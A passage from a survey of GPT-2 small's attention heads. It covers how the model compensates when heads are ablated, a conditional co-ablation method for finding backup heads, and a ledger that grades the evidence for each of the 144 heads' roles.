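If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They call the figure directional because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect and limits each token's share to between 0 and 100%. In GPT-2 small, they found that zero-ablating head 11.3 changed the scaling factor much more than other kinds of ablation did. When Gong and colleagues held every normalisation step's scaling factors at their normal values on the name task, the backups still showed about 80% of their usual growth in importance, so rescaling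 is a minor part of the backups' response.

The last mechanism involves MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In GPT-2 small, they ablated head 9.11 and measured every neuron in the final MLP. The neurons that compensated most were usually ones that normally lower the correct token's logit. This evidence comes from a single head, and in another model the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

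Researchers have observed all of these mechanisms in GPT-2 small, but the measurements come from different experiments and can't be added together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give a single breakdown for GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, the model made up 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 and the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 of the 0.97 for normalisation.

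Self-repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads' direct contribution was 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model compensated for the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model compensated for only about a quarter. The trend seems to reverse for induction in the GPT-2 family. Wang found that removing the five strongest induction heads did far less harm in the medium and large models than in the small one, though five heads are a smaller share of a larger model.

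### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that is completely inactive in the intact model looks exactly like a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that in this extreme case, no score based only on each head's own behaviour in the intact model can tell the two apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every head twice:

1. Run the intact model, then remove one candidate head and record how all the logits change.
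2. Restore the candidate and remove the primary heads, here the three name movers, to get a new baseline.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

If $z_0$ is the vector of logits from the intact model and $z_M$ the vector after removing a set of heads $M$, the score of candidate $u$ given primary heads $P$ is

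$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities. A change to a likely token's logit therefore counts more than the same change to an unlikely token's, and raising every logit by the same amount doesn't count at all.

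With only two possible answers, $\mathcal{E}$ would be proportional to the square of the change in the logit difference, so we can apply it to the earlier example. Removing head B changes the logit difference by 0 when P is present and by 1.8 when P is gone, so B scores 1.8² − 0² = 3.24. Removing head C lowers the logit difference by 2.0 in both cases, so C scores 2.0² − 2.0² = 0. C would rank above B (4.0 against 3.24) if we looked only at the model without P, but the subtraction removes the importance C already had when P was present.

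### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues scored the other 141 heads on 96 name prompts and checked where the eight known backup heads ranked. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
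| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The attribution scores use gradients to estimate each head's importance. The best of them ranks an average backup head below about 45 of the 133 other heads, while conditional co-ablation ranks it below about eight. Comparing the two states matters more than how each is measured. When Gong and colleagues took the same before-and-after difference using the best attribution score, its AUC rose to 0.938.

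Any large disturbance might have produced a similar ranking, so they also tried removing other heads. From 5,000 random sets of three, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage done, size of the change in the logits, and depth in the model. On new prompts, removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, while removing the name movers still gave about 0.94. This is strong evidence that the backups' growth in importance depends on which heads are removed.

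The ranking is less useful for picking out individual heads. Only four of the eight backups are in its top eight, and six are in its top 20. Simpler measures also do well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96. Neither requires removing anything, though the second works only if the researcher already knows what the backups should attend to.

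To test whether the selected heads cause the compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. The four top-ranked heads missing from the original list may therefore contribute to the compensation too.

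Other evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. They found three known backups and two other heads, 11.1 and 11.6. These two also avoid names that the name movers have written, according to the weight ranks from McDougall and colleagues.

The method is much less accurate when heads other than the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues also removed S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Across all four kinds of primary head, including name movers, the average rank correlation between the method's scores and these contributions was only 0.12.

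### A function or a by-product?

Calling a head a "backup" suggests that it exists to replace another head. Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout might lead a model to develop such heads. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so the model could benefit from having components that can replace others. But *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

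Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many heads read the partial prediction in the residual stream and add whatever is still missing. The first head able to add the name does so, and later heads then don't need to. If a researcher removes that head, the name is still missing, so a later head adds it. The later head is doing its usual job rather than serving as a dedicated replacement.

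Rushing and Nanda found that, on more varied text, backup heads sometimes move names even when no heads have been removed. When they gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers read, skipping the layers in between, the backup heads began to move names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue. Head 10.6 fits this account. In the intact model, it already gives 0.29 of its attention to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21.

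The heads' other roles are further evidence that they are not dedicated backups. Head 10.2 copies digits and helps complete web addresses, and head 10.10 copies letters into acronyms. The remaining mechanisms are even more clearly by-products. Head 10.7 suppresses less because there is less to suppress, and normalisation rescales the residual stream after any change.

The hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda report that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, though they describe this as anecdotal. This is compatible with Wang's finding that other heads can substitute for previous-token head 4.11, because when several heads do the same job in parallel, the remaining ones can make up for a removed head without changing their own output.

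On balance, the by-product view has better support. "Backup name mover" describes what happens in an ablation experiment, and even there it is inaccurate for 9.0 and 9.7. A more direct test would be to check whether the later backups write more at places in ordinary text where the name movers write little.

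## The ledger: what is recorded for each head, and how many have a known role

Labels such as "induction head" and "backup name mover" are based on very different kinds of evidence, so the ledger below grades the evidence for each head's role.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), another task study in the ledger, examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was dreadful, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Using a cut-off of 5% damage to the logit difference, the study identified by patching the four heads with the most direct influence on the answer: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. The last three draw mainly on the adjective and the verb, but 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie".

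Path patching suggested that this happens because 8.5 reads a summary of the sentiment held at "movie". Heads 7.1 and 7.5 build that summary by attending from "movie" to the adjective and the verb. Patching the routes from 7.1 and 7.5 through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. Lower cut-offs added three heads with weaker effects: 6.4, another summariser; 9.10, another summary reader; and 11.9, which reads the sentiment words directly. All nine results come from one sentence template.

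### How the ledger grades a head

The ledger grades each head by its best-supported role. In ascending order, the grades are "described", "scored", "tested on a task" and "explained on ordinary text". A head that clearly matters on a task, but whose role there is uncertain, is graded "effect", which falls between "scored" and "tested".

The verb and bracket studies are too weak to count as tests here. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* calls its own reading of the heads' attention inconclusive.

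The ledger's feature descriptions come from the paper by Kissane and colleagues and the post that preceded it. The ledger does not use the survey's spreadsheet, which has a brief note on each of the 144 heads.

### Layers 0 to 3

| Head | Role | Grade | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token head | Tested (names) | Membership tester; features for "of" |
| 0.3 | Attends to the current token | Effect (greater-than) | – |
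| 0.4 | Attends to the current token | Scored | Unresponsive to a verb's subject |
| 0.5 | Duplicate-token head | Effect (greater-than) | Membership tester |
| 0.8 | Tracks topics, such as cars | Described | Scans for the subject |
| 0.9 | Long-range context | Described | – |
| 0.10 | Fuzzy duplicate-token head | Effect (names) | Attends to the current token |
| 1.0 | Carries earlier initials forward | Effect (acronyms) | Scans for the subject |
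| 1.1 | Closing brackets | Scored | Tracks "and" |
| 1.4 | Closing brackets | Scored | – |
| 1.5 | Items in a series | Effect (series) | Attends to plausible nouns |
| 1.6 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 1.8 | Long-range context, weakly | Described | – |
| 1.11 | Membership tester | Scored | Attends to the current token |
| 2.0 | Phrases after "not" or "never" | Described | – |
| 2.1 | In the verb circuit, role unclear | Described | – |
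| 2.2 | Previous-token head | Tested (names) | Carries earlier initials forward |
| 2.3 | Phrases after "both" or "before" | Described | – |
| 2.5 | Previous-token head | Scored | Subjects of directions and logical relations |
| 2.6 | Closing brackets | Scored | In the verb circuit |
| 2.7 | Several kinds of context | Described | – |
| 2.9 | Previous-token head | Scored | An entity, then what it did |
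| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | Tested (names) | Prefix-attention head |
| 3.2 | Previous-token head | Scored | Subjects of words such as "so" and "by" |
| 3.6 | Previous-token head | Scored | Government bodies; extremes |
| 3.7 | Previous-token head | Scored | – |
| 3.8 | Previous-token head | Scored | – |
| 3.11 | Order, completeness and extremes | Described | – |

### Layers 4 to 7

| Head | Role | Grade | Other labels |
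|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 4.4 | Items in a series | Effect (series) | Attends to plausible nouns |
| 4.5 | Closing brackets | Scored | What is typical or extreme |
| 4.7 | Attends to the current token, weakly | Scored | Weak duplicate-token head; hub |
| 4.10 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | Tested (names) | Carries earlier initials forward |
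| 5.0 | Induction head, weakly | Scored | – |
| 5.1 | Long-prefix induction head | Tested (greater-than, random repeats) | – |
| 5.3 | Closing brackets | Scored | – |
| 5.5 | Short-prefix induction head | Tested (names, greater-than, random repeats) | – |
| 5.6 | Previous-token head | Scored | – |
| 5.8 | Fuzzy induction head | Effect (names, acronyms) | Carries earlier initials forward |
| 5.9 | Fuzzy induction head | Effect (names) | – |
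| 5.10 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | Context head |
| 5.11 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 6.0 | In the verb circuit, role unclear | Described | – |
| 6.3 | Closing brackets | Scored | Active verbs after a comma |
| 6.4 | Summarises sentiment | Effect (sentiment) | – |
| 6.5 | Reaching agreement | Described | – |
| 6.6 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 6.7 | Local context, such as payment | Described | – |
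| 6.8 | Previous-token head | Scored | – |
| 6.9 | Induction head | Tested (names, greater-than, random repeats) | Supplies context for a weekday |
| 6.11 | Endings of particular verbs and phrases | Described | – |
| 7.1 | Summarises sentiment | Tested (sentiment) | Attends to plausible nouns |
| 7.2 | Induction head | Tested (random repeats) | "Non-standard" induction |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition head | Tested (names) | – |
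| 7.5 | Summarises sentiment | Tested (sentiment) | Many themes, including family |
| 7.6 | Closing brackets | Scored | – |
| 7.8 | How things are going | Described | – |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Tested (names) | Reasoning and justification |
| 7.10 | Induction head | Tested (greater-than, random repeats) | – |
| 7.11 | Passes on items in a series | Effect (series) | Resembles a previous-token head |

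### Layers 8 to 11

| Head | Role | Grade | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Supplies context for a weekday | Effect (weekdays) | Copies prepositions |
| 8.3 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | – |
| 8.5 | Reads the sentiment summary | Tested (sentiment) | Paired constructions; closing brackets |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | Tested (names) | Supplies context for a weekday |
| 8.8 | Passes on a start year | Tested (greater-than) | Comparisons of quantity or time |
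| 8.10 | S-inhibition head | Tested (names) | Attends to plausible nouns |
| 8.11 | Copies initials and years | Tested (acronyms, greater-than) | – |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Effect (names) | Specific abstract concepts |
| 9.1 | Successor head | Tested (series, weekdays, greater-than) | – |
| 9.2 | Reads sentiment words | Tested (sentiment) | Topics such as death and discrimination |
| 9.4 | Attends to plausible nouns | Scored | In the verb circuit |
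| 9.6 | Name mover | Tested (names) | – |
| 9.7 | Backup name mover | Effect (names) | – |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Tested (names, acronyms) | Letter mover |
| 9.10 | Reads the sentiment summary | Effect (sentiment) | Joining words; closing brackets |
| 10.0 | Name mover | Tested (names) | In the verb circuit |
| 10.1 | Reads sentiment words | Tested (sentiment) | Backup name mover; physical properties |
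| 10.2 | Copies digits; completes web addresses | Tested (digits, links) | Backup name mover |
| 10.3 | Copies the given weekday | Tested (weekdays) | Closing brackets |
| 10.4 | Reads sentiment words | Tested (sentiment) | Separators, such as the colon in a time |
| 10.5 | Closing brackets | Scored | Counterfactuals and tense |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Effect (names) | Official titles |
| 10.7 | Copy-suppression head | Explained | Negative name mover |
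| 10.10 | Letter mover | Tested (acronyms) | Backup name mover |
| 10.11 | Certain conceptual relationships | Described | – |
| 11.1 | Possible backup name mover | Scored | – |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | Effect (names) | – |
| 11.3 | Long-range context | Described | Backup name mover |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | Tested (acronyms) | In the verb circuit |
| 11.6 | Possible backup name mover | Scored | In the verb circuit |
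| 11.7 | In the verb circuit, role unclear | Described | – |
| 11.8 | Closing brackets | Scored | – |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | Effect (names) | Reads sentiment words |
| 11.10 | Copy-suppression head, probably | Tested (names) | Negative name mover |

### Heads with no more than a feature description

The tables list 95 heads. For 11 of them (0.9, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.11, 6.5, 6.7, 6.11, 7.8 and 10.11), the only evidence is one person's reading of ten features.

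The other 49 heads have no entry in the tables, so the spreadsheet's notes are the only descriptions of them:

- Layer 0: 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.11
- Layer 1: 1.2, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9, 1.10
- Layer 2: 2.4, 2.8, 2.10, 2.11
- Layer 3: 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.9, 3.10
- Layer 4: 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.6, 4.8, 4.9
- Layer 5: 5.2, 5.4, 5.7
- Layer 6: 6.1, 6.2, 6.10
- Layer 7: 7.0, 7.4, 7.7
- Layer 8: 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.7, 8.9
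- Layer 9: 9.3, 9.5, 9.8, 9.11
- Layer 10: 10.8, 10.9
- Layer 11: 11.0, 11.5, 11.11

Together these make 60 heads, or 42% of the model's heads. The ledger leaves out the 25 further heads that Elhelo and Geva linked to copying or suppressing names. Some of those 25 may be among these 60, so the number graded "scored" could be higher.

### The count

| Highest grade | Heads | Running total |
|---|---|---|
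| Explained on ordinary text | 1 | 1 |
| Tested on a task | 30 | 31 |
| Effect on a task, role uncertain | 17 | 48 |
| Scored | 31 | 79 |
| Described in the tables | 16 | 95 |
| Described only in the spreadsheet | 49 | 144 |

Of the 144 heads, 31 (22%) have a known role, if that means a role that has passed at least one test on a task. A few of these are borderline, including heads 7.2 and 7.5, which a stricter count would leave out. Head 7.2 qualifies only because it is one of the five strongest induction heads, and removing all five together destroyed most of the model's copying. Nobody has reported removing it alone. Head 7.5 qualifies on an effect of 4%.

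Of the 31 heads graded "scored", 17 got their score from the test with closing brackets or the test with plausible nouns, and neither test gives good evidence of what a head does. Nine of the other 14 have previous-token or induction scores, which at least measure a well-defined pattern.

Yamagiwa and colleagues give a different total, with 36 heads assigned to a class and 108 left without one. The 36 are 3 duplicate-token heads, 10 previous-token heads, 6 induction heads, 3 name movers, 2 negative name movers, 8 backup name movers and 4 S-inhibition heads. They include 22 of the 26 heads in the name circuit (all but 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 and 9.0) and 14 heads outside it.

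Twenty-two of the 108 unclassified heads, including 8.11 and 9.1, affect at least one task, so 108 is not the number of heads whose function is unknown. Ten of the 36 classified heads have no task result supporting their label. Nine of those ten are previous-token or induction heads that qualified based on their attention scores, and the tenth is 11.3.

The swap of 9.0 for 11.3 among the backup name movers matters little, since Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads doesn't significantly change the circuit's behaviour.

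### Heads that affect at least one task

The name circuit's 26 heads are the largest set found for any one task, and later studies keep finding some of the same heads. Each row of the table adds one task and lists only the heads that no earlier row includes.

| Task | Heads with an effect | New heads | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 26 | all 26 | 26 |
| Acronyms | 8 | 1.0, 8.11, 11.4 | 29 |
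| Greater-than | 10 | 0.3, 0.5, 5.1, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 35 |
| Series | 5 | 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 | 38 |
| Weekdays | 6 | 8.1, 10.3 | 40 |
| Sentiment | 9 | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5, 8.5, 9.2, 9.10, 10.4 | 47 |
| Repeated random tokens | 5, as a group | 7.2 | 48 |

The prompts with false statements and the prompts with digits and links add no new heads. The total is therefore 48 distinct heads, a third of the model's 144.

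The total of 48 depends on what counts as an effect. Including the verb circuit would add nine heads, making 57. Lan and colleagues found three circuits for continuing a series, which contain 18 heads besides the five they focus on, and some of these may not be among the 48. The preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns could add more.

Which tasks add new heads matters more than the exact total. The acronym, series and weekday tasks mostly reuse heads already on the list, or add two or three. The sentiment task involves nine heads, and seven of them are new. Its prompts require the model to judge a description, whereas most of the other tasks involve copying or continuing something in the prompt. More studies of copying would probably add few heads to the list, but studies of other kinds of task might add many.

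### Where two labels meet

Many heads have a second label. The two labels may contradict each other, one may be a special case of the other, or each may be accurate for a different kind of text. Further study of a head normally adds a second label. When Elhelo and Geva read heads' functions from their weights, they found additional functions in every head that earlier studies had identified.

**Head 3.0** has been labeled both a duplicate-token head and a prefix-attention head. These labels conflict, and "duplicate-token" is better supported. Even in the test sentences used by Balogh, who proposed "prefix-attention", the head gave 0.277 of its attention to the first occurrence of a repeated word. "Prefix-attention" may still describe where the head attends when there is no duplicate.

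**Head 4.7: weak duplicate-token or Identity Head.** On repeated random tokens, head 4.7 attends far more to the current token than to earlier copies, so the labels conflict on that text and "Identity Head" fits better, though not well. Both labels could fit a head that matches tokens to the current one, since it might attend both to that token and to earlier copies, as head 0.5 does. The duplicate-token features come from web text, where nobody has reported measuring how head 4.7 divides its attention between the two.

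**Head 7.9** has two labels, S-inhibition and reasoning, which apply to different kinds of text. The name prompts contain no arguments, and the reasoning features show no sign of responding to repeated names. One rule might cover both, but nobody has proposed one, and Wang and colleagues list the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they don't understand. One could look for a common rule by measuring whether the component that carries the S-inhibition signal is also active in passages of reasoning.

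**Head 10.6: backup name mover or official titles.** These labels also come from different text, but they may be closely related. A title such as "President" often comes just before a name, and the vocabulary tokens closest to the head's output directions include many political words. A head that copies the names and titles of public figures could explain both labels and the political words. The simplest check would be to ablate the head on news stories and see whether the model gets worse at predicting titles, names or both.

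For other heads, the second label supports the first. Head 8.8 passes on the start year in the greater-than task, and its features involve comparing quantities or times, so the task looks like one instance of a broader role. Head 9.2 reads sentiment words, and its features include death, discrimination and problems, topics that usually carry a negative tone. Head 0.4 puts 0.826 of its attention on the current token, which fits the verb study's finding that its attention hardly depends on the subject.

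Previous-token heads 2.5, 2.9, 3.2 and 3.6 also have compatible labels, one for position and one for content.

The findings for head 8.5 are the hardest to reconcile. It reads a summary of sentiment, has features for constructions such as "either A or B", favours one particular number of closing brackets, and writes in directions close to "?" and "!". Sentiment is its best-supported role, because the feature label and the bracket score are both weak evidence, but the sentiment result comes from only one template.

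### Where the unexplained heads are

| Layers | Heads | Tested or explained | Effect only | Scored or described | Spreadsheet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1–4 | 48 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5–6 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 7–10 | 48 | 22 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 11 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the unexplained heads are in layers 1 to 6. Of the 72 heads there, 60 have no recorded effect on any task, compared with 20 of the 48 heads in layers 7 to 10. Apart from the induction heads and the heads that supply their input (2.2 and 4.11), the only head in layers 1 to 6 with a tested role is 3.0, a duplicate-token head.

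The methods probably account for part of this difference. Task studies usually start from the model's answer and work backwards, so they find late heads first. An early head's contribution may pass through several MLPs and many later heads, and each route may be too weak to stand out.

The prompts also barely use some early heads. Wang and colleagues chose only names, places and objects that are single tokens, so a head that joins fragments of longer words would have had almost nothing to join in the name task. Mean ablation would further hide such a head if it did the same thing in every prompt. Many features of early heads respond to single tokens or two-token phrases, which suggests that such routine work is common among these heads.

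Late heads are easier to label partly because their outputs resemble predictions of particular words. Kissane and colleagues noticed relatively many name-moving features among the first 30 random features they inspected in the later layers. They suggest that moving names might explain a surprisingly large share of what late attention does.

A head without a label may still be important. Heads 5.2 and 7.7 have no entries in the tables. But on the measure by which head 4.7 stood out as a hub, 7.7 ranks second in the model for receiving earlier heads' outputs through its keys, and 5.2 ranks fourth for receiving them through its values.
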